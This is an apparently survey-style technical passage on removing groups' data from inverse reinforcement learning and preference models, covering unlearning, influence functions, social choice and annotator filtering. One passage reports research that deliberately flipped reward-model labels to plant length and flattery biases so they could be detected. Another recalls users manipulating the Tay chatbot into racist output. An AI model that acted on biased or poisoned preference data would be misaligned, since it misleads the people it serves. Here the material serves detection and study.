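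The refit nevertheless gives a weight of −0.83, almost the same as the majority's true weight of −0.85, because two errors happen to nearly cancel. Some motorway commuters were not deleted, which alone would raise the weight to −0.75. But the deletion also removed the members of the majority who happened to take the motorway three times. The remaining majority members took it on only 28 per cent of their recorded trips, which alone would lower the weight to −0.94.

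The errors don't cancel when the group has a different size. The next table shows the same rule applied to other populations, in which the majority's true weight is always −0.85.

| Motorway group before deletion | Pooled weight before | Motorway group among those left | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.85 | 0% | −0.94 |
| 5% | −0.71 | 1.4% | −0.92 |
| 20% | −0.32 | 6.5% | −0.83 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 15.7% | −0.68 |

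In the first row there is no group to remove, and the deletion only exaggerates everyone's liking for the river road. In the last row, part of the motorway preference remains. This is accurate for the people still in the data, some of whom do prefer the motorway, but wrong for the majority that the analyst meant to study.

Deleting more people can make the estimate worse. Deleting everyone who took the motorway at least twice removes 97 per cent of the motorway group and 22 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 1 per cent of those left belong to the group, but the weight falls to −1.46 because the deletion also removes so many of the majority's motorway trips.

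The analyst can avoid this distortion by guessing membership from some trips and fitting the reward to others. If the analyst uses the first three trips to decide who stays and fits the reward only to a fourth, the remaining commuters take the motorway 34 per cent of the time, which gives a weight of −0.67. This is further from the truth than −0.83, but the whole error now comes from the motorway commuters who were missed. If the analyst can estimate that they make up 6.5 per cent of those left and take the motorway on 90 per cent of trips, the analyst can subtract their trips to recover the majority's share of 30 per cent and its weight of −0.85.

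## Removing a group from a model with several reward functions

If a model has several reward functions, an analyst can remove a group by dropping its reward function instead of refitting the model without the group's data. The two methods give the same result only if the group's trajectories did not affect the rest of the model.

### Dropping a reward or refitting without its data

Suppose a fifth of commuters put a weight of 2 on the river and the rest put a weight of 0, so the population mean is 0.4. The analyst uses a hierarchical model, which pulls each person's estimate towards that mean. If each estimate lies halfway between the mean and the weight estimated from the person's own trips alone, the estimates are 1.2 for the river lovers and 0.2 for everyone else.

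| | River lovers | Everyone else | Average of the rewards in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| River lovers' reward dropped | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refit without their data | – | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the river lovers' reward leaves everyone else's fitted reward for the river at 0.2, although none of them cares about it. The original fit attributed part of the river lovers' taste to the others, and dropping a reward doesn't reverse that. If a planner uses the average reward, dropping the river lovers' reward removes only half of their influence on the plan.

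In the standard version with normal distributions, if everyone had recorded nine times as many trips, each estimate would lie a tenth of the way to the mean, and the residual preference would be 0.04. The analyst can also remove the residual without starting again, by repeatedly recalculating the mean from the people who remain and updating their estimates. Each round halves the estimates, from 0.2 to 0.1, then to 0.05, and so on.

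Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of this kind. For each person or task i, the fit stops when

μ_i − μ(w_i) = κ·(w_i − w̄)

Here μ_i is person i's observed feature expectations, μ(w_i) is the feature expectations predicted by the weights w_i, w̄ is the mean of everyone's current weights, and κ sets how strongly each person's weights are pulled toward that mean. When κ = 0, this is ordinary feature matching. A positive κ keeps a person's weights closer to the mean, which also depends on everyone else's data, even if the weights then match that person's own behaviour less closely.

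The pull can reduce the number of trajectories needed to learn a reward function. Gleave and Habryka tested it in a grid world with three reward functions, one that favoured gold, one that favoured silver, and one that favoured both. Given 1,000 trajectories for each of two rewards, the method needed only two trajectories for the third to find a near-optimal policy for it. Fitting the third reward alone took at least 50. Refitting without a group may therefore make the model less accurate about remaining people with short records. But when the pull was strongest, the results varied widely between runs, and Gleave and Habryka suspect that the method had become too sensitive to the other rewards' trajectories.

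Removing a group can also change the estimated spread of people's rewards, which methods such as the one in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* infer along with the mean. In the river example, the standard deviation of the true weights is 0.8 with the river lovers and 0 without them. A model refitted without them would therefore tend to treat an unusual record among the remaining commuters as chance and pull that commuter's estimated weight more strongly towards the mean.

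### Shared rewards and shared networks

A similar trace of a removed group can remain in MSRD, Chen and colleagues' method, which splits each reward into a shared part and a personal part. In the running example, a penalty on squared personal weights that counted each type once gave a shared motorway weight of 0.67, with personal weights of +1.52 for the minority and −1.52 for the majority.

Removing the minority's personal weight leaves the majority's combined weight at −0.85, which is correct, but it also leaves the shared weight at 0.67. If the planner uses the shared reward for a newcomer with no recorded trips, it predicts that they will take the motorway 66 per cent of the time, while everyone left in the data takes it 30 per cent of the time. Refitting the model to the remaining data would put the whole −0.85 in the shared weight.

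The size of this trace depends on the penalty. If the penalty is on absolute weights and counts each person once, the shared weight is the median, −0.85, with or without the minority, so dropping the minority leaves no trace. MSRD's penalty also competes with the fit to the data, so, like the hierarchical model, it pulls the combined rewards towards each other.

Groups can also be linked less visibly, through a shared encoder. An encoder is a neural network that turns raw input, such as a street photograph, into a short list of numbers, and several groups' reward functions may use the same one. Suppose the encoder can output only one number. The removed group supplied most of the data and liked the river and quietness equally, so the encoder learned to output the sum of the two features. The remaining group cares only about quietness, but any linear reward on top of this encoder must give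 the river the same weight. Refitting that group's reward on the old encoder wouldn't help, because the encoder's output doesn't separate the two features, so the analyst would have to retrain the encoder too.

An encoder can learn things from the removed group's trips that aren't preferences. For example, it may learn to recognise rivers, which doesn't by itself add a preference for rivers to any reward function and may help the model interpret other people's routes. Keeping such an encoder could be reasonable if the analyst deleted the data to keep a preference out of the planner, but there is less reason to keep it if the analyst deleted the data because people withdrew consent.

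Gleave and Habryka's neural method, meta-AIRL, shares a starting point between tasks instead of an encoder. It repeatedly picks a task, trains a reward network on it from the current starting point, and moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. If each move covers a tenth of the distance and training on a given task always produces the same network, wherever it starts, about 12 per cent of a removed task's last contribution remains after 20 updates on other tasks. In practice, many networks can fit the same task, and short training tends to end near where it began, so the contribution could last longer. Meta-AIRL performed poorly on simulated robots, as did the single-task method it builds on, so those experiments give little indication of how much would remain.

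*Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses one reward model for all sub-tasks and a code to select the sub-task. If a code is no longer used in such a model, the network's parameters stay the same.

### What refitting does to the other types

A mixture model assigns trajectories to reward types. An analyst who drops a type also has to stop the fitting loop. If the loop continues on all the data, it assigns the minority's trips to the remaining types. When only the river type is left, its weight moves from −0.85 to the pooled value of −0.32.

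Deleting the minority's trips and refitting avoids this. But if the analyst keeps K, the number of types, at two, the model has one more type than it needs. Suppose 100 of the remaining commuters recorded three trips each, and 38 never took the motorway, 38 took it once, 20 took it twice, and 4 took it every time. If each commuter has a 30 per cent probability of taking the motorway on any trip, numbers like these can easily arise by chance. But the best-fitting model with two types still puts 71 per cent of the commuters in a type with a weight of −0.48 and 29 per cent in one with a weight of −2.22.

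An analyst might mistake the type at −0.48 for a weaker form of the deleted motorway preference, when it is only half of an artificial split. Here, the analyst could detect the mistake with the Bayesian information criterion, because the extra type raises the log-likelihood by 0.94 and the gain needed to justify two more parameters with 100 commuters is about 4.6. The spare type can also represent a real division that the old model had too few types to represent, so an analyst shouldn't match types before and after a deletion by their position in the output.

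If the method infers K, a type that has lost members may instead merge into another. In the earlier Dirichlet-process example, seven commuters belonged to the river type and two to the motorway type. A tenth commuter, who took the motorway on all three recorded trips, had a 10 per cent chance of joining the river type. That chance rises to 16 per cent if one of the two motorway commuters withdraws and to 43 per cent if both do, even though the tenth commuter's own trips haven't changed. This weight transfer between people can remove a preference from the model while someone who holds it is still in the data.

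Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, observed types merging even without a deletion. Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid of coloured objects, and each type favoured a different colour. With two types and ten trajectories of each, the method eventually sorted every trajectory correctly. With three types, on a grid where blue covered 54 per cent of the squares and black 17 per cent, it found three types for a while but repeatedly merged the demonstrators who liked blue with those who liked black, because their trajectories overlapped too much.

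The number of types the method found also depended on how long it ran. On the data with two types, it still found three or four after 300 rounds in every setting that Katupilla and Lakshminath tried, but their main run of 500 rounds settled on two. An analyst who compares one short run before a deletion with one short run after it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the deletion.

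Some methods are designed to favour merging clusters. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) wanted robots to learn from workers who sorted onions either by picking them up for inspection or by rolling them to expose more of the surface. Their objective includes a term that favours a small number of clusters, and their update rule makes a trajectory less likely to leave a large cluster than a small one. Deleting most of the rolling recordings would therefore make the remaining ones more likely to end up in a cluster with the picking recordings.

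### Combining rewards into one policy

A planner that serves everyone needs a single policy, even when every group's reward has been estimated correctly. A common approach is to weight each group's reward r_k by c_k, where the weights add up to 1, and optimise the sum Σ_k c_k·r_k. Removing a group means setting its c_k to zero and rescaling the other weights.

Excluding a group may not change the decision. If the commuters' groups count in proportion to their size, the combined weight on the motorway is −0.24, and a planner that picks the best road sends everyone along the river. Excluding the motorway minority changes the weight to −0.85, so the planner still picks the river road. The minority would have to count for about 28 per cent of the total to change the decision.

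Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study the general form of this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a robot acts on behalf of a person whose reward it doesn't know at first. Their version has several people, called principals, who may want different things. One solution they describe runs IRL on each person's trajectories separately, uses a social welfare function to combine the inferred rewards, and finds the best policy for the combined reward. The welfare function could be the sum of everyone's rewards, or the reward of whoever is worst off.

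The function used to combine the groups' rewards determines whose exclusion changes the choice. In the earlier table of options X, Y and Z, X has the highest sum with or without the smallest group. Maximising the lowest value instead selects Z, because everyone values Z at 2, while the smallest group values Y at 1 and X at 0. Under this rule, excluding the smallest group changes the choice to Y, but excluding the 30 per cent group leaves it at Z.

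Two inferred rewards can also conflict because one of them is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheaper ones. The options are a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6, and a 1-hour flight for $9. Her statement implies weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past choices imply the reverse. Averaging the weights selects the $2 flight, which is not the best flight under either set of weights. The paper's method instead keeps a range of possible rewards, so that the assistant can tell it should ask Alice. Asking helps because Alice has one true preference, whereas asking two people with different rewards would only confirm that they disagree.

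### Demonstrators who misrepresent their preferences

People who know how a planner combines rewards may have a reason to mislead it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues call a method straightforward if every person has a way of demonstrating that is best for them whatever the others do. They apply two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care much more about the robot's later behaviour than about the demonstration itself. A deterministic method is then straightforward only if one person decides everything or if the robot is limited to two possible trajectories. Methods that use chance have slightly more options, because they can draw at random between rules that have only two outcomes and rules that let one person choose.

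Suppose commuters choose among the motorway, the river road and a hill road, and the pooled reward has a separate weight for each. The pooled reward then ranks the roads by their share of the trips. If 40 per cent of trips use the motorway, 35 per cent the river road and 25 per cent the hill road, a planner that picks the highest-ranked road sends everyone along the motorway. If the hill drivers like the motorway least, they gain by recording trips on the river road instead, because the river road then has 60 per cent of the trips and the planner picks it.

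Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues tested such manipulation on a small grid with three features. Two simulated people each gave one trajectory, and the robot fitted one maximum-entropy reward to both and followed the best policy for it. The second person liked the first two features. When the first person wanted only the first feature, the second person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person wanted only the third, a computer search found a dishonest trajectory that served the second person better. In it, the second person exaggerated so that the average of the two trajectories would be close to what they wanted. The experiment used a pooled reward, so it doesn't measure how easily people could manipulate separately inferred rewards, although the impossibility theorems also apply to those.

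A later paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that a computer can find such a trajectory in polynomial time, so the difficulty of computing one offers little protection. The consequences for the demonstrator offer more, because a commuter who drives the wrong way for months to influence a planner has to put up with those drives. The paper gives a person's own demonstration a weight of β relative to the robot's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers and no trajectory can earn more than M, honesty is best whenever β exceeds M, because a worse demonstration loses at least β and can gain at most M. (The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but a trajectory of T steps then needs a threshold T times as high.) In the paper's grid experiment, the second person became honest when β exceeded about 100, and total welfare rose.

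Everyday trips are therefore more trustworthy than demonstrations that people record specially for a planner. But even honest demonstrations mainly show what people like best. In an example from Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle action has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person ever demonstrates it if both always choose their favourite.

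### Measuring a policy by its effect on people

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make different ways of combining preferences easier to compare. They consider a model that answers questions z, each a choice between two options, and people whose rewards are linear in the options' features. The model's impact is the vector

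ψ = E_z[(P_z − ½)·φ_z]

where P_z is the probability that the model picks the first option and φ_z is that option's features minus the other's. The impact measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. A person with weights w_n gains w_n·ψ compared with the coin toss.

The model's parameters affect people nonlinearly, but welfare is linear in ψ, the same property that made feature expectations useful for one demonstrator. The set of achievable impacts is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable. Finding the policy with the highest total welfare is therefore a linear optimisation, and each limit on how much someone may lose adds one linear constraint.

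The commuters' choice between two roads has one feature, so ψ is the motorway's share minus one half. The table compares several rules, with gains measured against a coin toss.

| Rule | Motorway share | Minority's gain | Majority's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | 0% | −1.10 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Random dictatorship | 20% | −0.66 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Nobody loses more than half of their best possible gain | 25% | −0.55 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
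| Pooled reward, matching the recorded trips | 42% | −0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Nobody loses anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under a random dictatorship. This fits Gibbard's theorem, since the rule is a random draw among methods in which one person chooses. The planner can use a single model instead of a separate one for each person. A model with a motorway weight of ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 takes the motorway 20 per cent of the time and gives each person the same expected welfare as the random dictatorship. In general, one model can match the target impact exactly if the target lies inside the achievable set, and as closely as desired if it lies on the boundary.

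Excluding the minority has no effect under the first rule, which already sends everyone along the river. Under the random dictatorship, it lowers the motorway's share from 20 per cent to zero, and the minority loses another 0.44. People lose most from exclusion when the combining rule had given them some influence.

A random dictatorship can do badly because it ignores how strongly people feel. If a tenth of people have a weight of 10 in favour of an option and the rest have a weight of −1, the average weight is +0.1, which favours the option. The rule picks it only 10 per cent of the time, so it does worse on average than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when there are at least two independent features, the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare.

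Limits on harm work by changing the groups' weights. If a person or group would fall below a floor, the best policy is the same as if the planner had given them just enough extra weight to reach it. In the table's third row, the minority's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.31 while the majority's stays at 0.8. At those weights the two roads are equally good, so the floor determines how the policy mixes them. A floor for a whole group protects only its combined preference, so individual members can still lose more.

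Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to data from four domains, including comparisons of chatbot responses by 2,387 annotators. In the chatbot data, the welfare-maximising rule, the pooled reward and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare. Most of that loss came from a few people whose floors the policy would otherwise have broken. Across the four domains, the random dictatorship lost only part of the best achievable welfare, so the worst case did not occur.

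These results are calculated from fitted preferences, not reported by people who used the resulting models. The researchers included chatbot annotators with as few as 20 responses and estimated 15 weights for each, so some people who appear to have unusual preferences may just have noisy estimates. Comparisons of total welfare also have the earlier problem that a large fitted weight may only reflect consistent choices.

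### Excluding a group or limiting its influence

Withdrawn consent is the clearest reason to exclude a group. Limiting a group's influence or protecting it with a floor requires an estimate of what the group wants, which comes from its data, and people who have withdrawn consent have asked for that use of their data to stop. Setting their weight to zero isn't enough either, because their data may still affect other people's estimates, so the analyst has to refit the model without it.

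Another reason to remove a group is to prevent manipulation. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues use this as an example of people distorting a shared system with extreme inputs. Giving such users a small weight offers little protection if they can exaggerate freely, since multiplying their reward by a hundred cancels dividing their weight by a hundred. A weight of zero prevents this, as does rescaling everyone's reward to the same size, although rescaling also hides real differences in how strong people's preferences are.

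The main argument against exclusion is that the excluded people usually still have to live with the policy. Suppose one road plan is worth 1.00 to everyone else and 0 to the excluded group, and another is worth 1.01 to everyone else and −100 to the excluded group. A planner that gives the group no weight chooses the second plan. Disapproving of one of the group's preferences, such as a taste for speeding, doesn't justify ignoring the traffic noise outside their homes.

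Excluding a group also removes the influence of people wrongly assigned to it. In the earlier example with three trips per commuter, these are the 13 per cent of people assigned to the motorway type who really belong to the majority. And if commuters find out that the planner ignores anyone who always takes the motorway, those who like it have a reason to record an occasional trip along the river.

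Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a compromise that limits how much a person's preferences may reduce everyone else's welfare. The limit can also apply to a group. In the example where a tenth of people have a weight of 10 and the rest have −1, maximising welfare means always picking the option, which leaves each of the others 0.5 worse off than a coin toss would. Excluding the tenth means never picking it. If the analyst instead allows the others to lose at most 0.2 each, the planner picks the option 70 per cent of the time.

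In the formula for this limit, the person's weight stays the same and everyone else's rises. The person's share of the influence therefore shrinks but never becomes negative, although Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the limit as subtracting the person's preferences from the objective. Here the group's share falls only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Exclusion is the strictest version of the limit, in which the others must do at least as well as under the policy they would have chosen by themselves.

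An analyst can also give a group zero weight in the objective but limit how much it can lose. This would suit the speeding drivers, whose taste shouldn't shape the routes but who still need to get to work. But if the analyst measures losses with the group's own reward function, every slow road counts as a loss, and a strict enough limit would force the planner to offer fast ones. The analyst would have to leave the taste for speed out of the calculation, which is possible only if the analyst can use the drivers' trips to distinguish it from an ordinary wish to arrive early.

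## Experiments on removing demonstrators and annotators

No published experiment appears to have deleted the demonstrations of people with a distinct preference, refitted an IRL model, and measured how much of that preference remained in the inferred reward. The closest is Xue and colleagues' comparison of rewards for a simulated running robot, learned from two strategies and from three. Going from three strategies to two amounts to deleting one and refitting, and the two original strategies scored higher without the third. But the comparison measured how well the policies performed, not whether the third strategy had influenced the rewards learned for the other two.

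The other evidence is indirect and comes from robot policies that copy actions without inferring a reward, estimates of how much individual demonstrations or comparisons matter, and attempts to filter out ratings from unreliable annotators.

### Making a robot policy forget demonstrations

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, trained a robot arm to carry a cup to a target. The cup was placed correctly in 100 of their 130 demonstrations, but in the other 30 it was released at the wrong point and toppled. They then considered a hypothetical request to remove those 30.

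One policy was retrained from scratch on the other 100 demonstrations. The researchers compared it with cheaper edits to the policy already trained on all 130:

- Redirection teaches the policy to replace the wrong actions with correct ones from similar situations, at the points where the 30 demonstrations depart from the others.
- Gradient ascent increases the policy's error on the 30 demonstrations.
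- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the 100 for the same number of steps. It serves as a control, since extra training alone might change the policy.

Li and colleagues judged each edit by its behaviour and by the evidence it left behind. They gave the edited and retrained policies the same recorded situations and measured how much their actions differed. Even two policies retrained on the same data differ somewhat, because training is partly random, so they used the average difference between retrained policies as a floor. Near the point where the demonstrations diverge, this floor was 1.81 units of joint movement. The original policy was 3.99 units from the retrained one and the redirected policy was 3.45, so redirection closed (3.99 − 3.45)/(3.99 − 1.81), or about a quarter, of the gap between the original policy and the floor.

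Li and colleagues looked for evidence with a membership attack, which guesses that a demonstration was in the training data if the policy reproduces it unusually accurately. The detection score is the probability that the attack ranks one of the 30 demonstrations above a similar one that no policy was trained on. A perfect attack scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. The attack scored 0.639 on the retrained policies, even though they were trained without the 30 demonstrations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations compared. The target score for an edited policy is therefore 0.639 rather than 0.5.

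The table shows results for ACT, a type of policy. The last column is the policy's error on the 30 demonstrations divided by the retrained policies' error, so a value of 1 would match retraining.

| Policy | Successful trials | Behavioural gap closed | Detection score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on 100 | 20 of 20 | 100% (by definition) | 0.639 | 1 |
| Original | 5 of 20 | 0% | 1.000 | 0.22 |
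| Redirection | 18 of 20 | 24.9% | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 of 20 | 3% | 1.000 | 0.19 |

Redirection nearly restored the robot's success rate, but the attack could still identify the removed demonstrations perfectly. The difference between 18 and 20 successes isn't statistically significant, though 20 trials are too few to show that the two policies are equally good.

Redirection changed the policy mainly around the moment of divergence, which takes up 8.6 per cent of the removed recordings. There, its error matched that of the retrained policies. In the last part of the recordings, which takes up 37 per cent, the relative error rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The policy no longer toppled the cup, but it still reproduced much of the rest of the removed movements.

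The size of the behavioural improvement also depends on which steps are counted. ACT plans 50 steps at a time, and the robot carries out 25 of them. Redirection closed 24.9 per cent of the gap over the steps carried out and 75.1 per cent over the full plan, because the original policy's largest errors were in steps that the robot never carried out.

A low detection score isn't enough to show that removal worked. After 300 steps of gradient ascent, the score was 0.557, no higher than after retraining, but the relative error had risen to 1.59. The policy was now worse at the 30 demonstrations than a policy that had never seen them, and its actions were further from the retrained policy's than before the edit. The score didn't reflect this because it depends only on the ranking of the errors, not their size. When the researchers repeated the full edit on two other policies trained in the same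 way, the detection scores were 0.913 and 0.863, so the result depended heavily on chance in the original training.

### Testing whether an edit matches retraining

Li and colleagues combined the behavioural difference, the detection score and the relative error into a single test. They retrained the policy 19 times on the same 100 demonstrations and scored every retrained and edited policy on how unusual it was among the retrained ones. If an edited policy were equivalent to a retrained one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being more unusual than all 19 retrained policies.

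In general, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of retrained policies at least as unusual)/20

Every edited ACT policy was more unusual than all 19 retrained ones, so each had p = 0.05, the lowest value possible with 19 retrainings. The edited policies scored between 16 and 57, while the most unusual retrained policy scored 3.3. The test can reject an edit, but passing it doesn't prove that the edit removed everything, since another measure might still reveal a difference. The test is mainly useful for research, because anyone who can retrain 19 times doesn't need an edit.

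The number of successful trials was an even less reliable guide to removal for π0.5, a larger robot model that Li and colleagues adapted to the same task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its successes from 2 to 18 out of 20, compared with 19 for the retrained version. Yet its actions in the recorded situations moved only 4.6 per cent of the way towards the retrained policy's, and the detection score stayed at 1.000. The original π0.5 policy had also placed the cup correctly from two starting positions, so a test limited to those positions would have shown nothing to remove.

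These experiments support doing a refit instead of adjusting the old weights, at least when the aim is to erase someone's data. But they can't show whether a refit removes a preference, because the retrained policy is itself the standard of comparison. It meets that standard by definition, even if the remaining demonstrators share the removed preference. In these experiments they didn't share it, because the researchers had made the 100 remaining demonstrations consistently correct.

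The removed group was also unusually easy to identify. In a set of simulated robot tasks, Li and colleagues used the trained model's errors to choose which demonstrations to remove. When they built a fault into 60 of 240 demonstrations, the method flagged exactly those 60. When they instead used real labels for less skilled operators, only 43 per cent of the flagged demonstrations came from those operators. Less skilled operators don't all make the same mistake, and some of their demonstrations are good.

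On the constructed version, the researchers also compared 14 ways of editing a policy. Only redirection recovered any of the success lost to the faulty demonstrations, between 12 and 33 per cent of it. A method called EU-k came closest to the retrained policies' detection score, but the robot could hardly do the task afterwards.

Redirection also needs other people's actions in the same situations. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, 80 of the 286 demonstrations were mirror images that aimed for the wrong side. Of the steps that the edit could have changed, only 3.65 per cent had a wrong action in a situation that the correct demonstrations also covered. Li and colleagues had set a minimum of 5 per cent in advance, so they didn't try the edit. An analyst would have the same problem if only the removed drivers had used the harbour district, since the remaining trips would show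 no alternative there.

Other researchers have edited rewards directly. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reduces the influence of selected training data on a chatbot's reward model, the network that scores its responses. It uses negative gradients, the same basic operation as gradient ascent, and then fine-tunes the chatbot. Because the edited reward may be worse for other prompts, the fine-tuning has to keep the responses to those prompts from getting worse. The method is meant to improve particular responses with little computation, so its success wouldn't show that the edited reward matches one refitted without a group of annotators.

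### Estimating which demonstrations matter

CUPID, the method by Agia and colleagues for choosing robot demonstrations, applies influence functions to whether the robot succeeds at its task:

1. Train a policy to imitate all the demonstrations.
2. Run it several times, and score each run +1 for success and −1 for failure.
3. For every action in these runs, estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered the probability of that action.
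4. Add up these effects, multiplied by the score of the run, to get each demonstration's influence on the robot's success.

Agia and colleagues ranked a demonstration low if it made the policy more likely to take actions from failed runs. After removing low-ranked demonstrations, they used less than 33 per cent of the data to train policies that matched the best published results on a set of simulated tasks. All the original demonstrations had completed the task, so a demonstration can succeed and still make the learned policy worse.

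*ATHENA* (2026) adapts the approach to large models that take images and instructions as input, and *TUCO* (2026) uses it to select simulated demonstrations for robots that will work in the real world.

CUPID can't show whose preferences a policy reflects. Two groups of commuters may both reach work reliably while one prefers the river and the other the motorway, and a score based on arrival doesn't measure that difference. If the analyst instead scored runs by time spent beside the river, CUPID would rank the demonstrations by their effect on that time. It would still estimate their effect on the policy's behaviour, not on an inferred reward.

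Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained the models on 15,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, after switching some labels to create a bias. They switched 6.56 per cent of the labels in one data set to favour longer responses, and 4.17 per cent in another to favour flattery.

To find the changed labels, they estimated how each comparison d affected the reward model's error on a separate validation set:

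I(d) = −g_val·H⁻¹·g_d

Here g_val is the gradient of the error on the validation set, g_d is the gradient of the error on the comparison, and H is the curvature matrix of the training error. A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the validation error. The validation set for length contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was short, and the one for flattery contained 171 in which the better response was objective.

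The method detected the altered labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier-detection methods did. It also flagged comparisons in the original data. People checked 100 of these and judged 47 to be mislabelled. The other 53 were apparently not mistakes, so deleting all 100 would have removed valid opinions along with errors.

The validation set determines what counts as harmful. In the running example, the pooled model predicts that people take the motorway on 42 per cent of trips, and H is 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.244. If the validation set contains only the majority's trips, of which 30 per cent use the motorway, g_val is 0.12 and each motorway trip has an influence of +0.29, which makes it harmful. If it contains only the minority's trips, g_val is −0.48 and the same trip has an influence of −1.14, which makes it helpful.

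The formula also gives every motorway trip the same score, whoever made it. An analyst who used the majority's validation set and deleted every trip with a harmful score would delete the majority's own motorway trips too. Only river trips would remain, and no finite weight would fit them. Averaging each person's scores would separate the groups better, but would still misclassify some people with short records.

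Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, and used the influence scores to adjust Bob's judgements towards Alice's. This makes sense if Alice knows better, but if the two merely want different things, it replaces Bob's preference with hers.

### Removing votes and refitting exactly

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of deletions and also carried them out. They studied chatbot rankings based on people's votes between pairs of responses. These rankings use the same Bradley–Terry model as RLHF reward models.

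Checking every possible set of deletions would take too long, so the researchers used an influence approximation to choose the votes whose removal seemed most likely to reverse two chatbots' positions. They then deleted those votes and refitted the model exactly, so every reversal they report is real. A ranking that the search didn't change could still be unstable, because the approximation may miss some sets of votes.

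On Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, deleting 0.003 per cent of the votes, or one or two votes in a data set of 50,000, changed which chatbot ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were more stable.

This is a worst-case result about individual votes. The researchers chose which votes to remove based on their effect. Removing a subgroup may have less effect, because its members voted both ways and much of their influence may cancel out. The ranking was also fragile because the leading scores were so close that a tiny shift could change the winner. Likewise, if a route planner always picks the road with the highest score, deleting a few people could change every recommendation while barely changing the weights. An experiment on removal should therefore report changes in both the reward and the decision.

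### Filters that change more than noise

Analysts more often remove annotators for being unreliable than for having a particular preference. Removing unreliable annotators should leave the average opinion roughly unchanged if they make random errors around the same average as everyone else.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that this assumption failed for PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the annotator rated prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme barely helps predict the ratings.

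The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half, those with higher ratios, would therefore raise the average harm rating as well as make the data less variable.

To see how this could affect training data, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their appendix, the label changed for 17 prompts when they kept only the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they kept only the inconsistent half. If the 18.6 per cent combines both counts, removing inconsistent annotators alone changed the label for a smaller share of prompts.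 Some labels would also change if a random half were removed, because five votes can easily go either way on a disputed prompt.

The ratio may measure a difference in opinion. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about drugs at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 30. Another gives 90 to every detailed request for help with something dangerous and 30 to every vague one, whatever the theme. If the themes contain similar mixes of detailed and vague requests, the first annotator has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, even if each would give the same ratings again a month later. Filtering by this ratio would keep people who judge prompts by theme and remove those who judge them by detail.

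Inconsistent ratings are better evidence of noise when the content is exactly the same. In another data set, PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and concluded that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real preference. That judgement involves interpretation.

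The annotators' age, education, politics and other characteristics predicted very little of the variation in inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore leave the demographic mix almost unchanged and still remove many people with a permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this would improve a reward model.

Removing the newcomers who missed the slip road changed only the scale of the weights, but this filter would change the direction of some judgements.

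*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on two data sets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, people who answer carelessly to get paid. One had 123 annotators rating harmful language, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers could therefore compare the filtered answers with those of the genuine participants.

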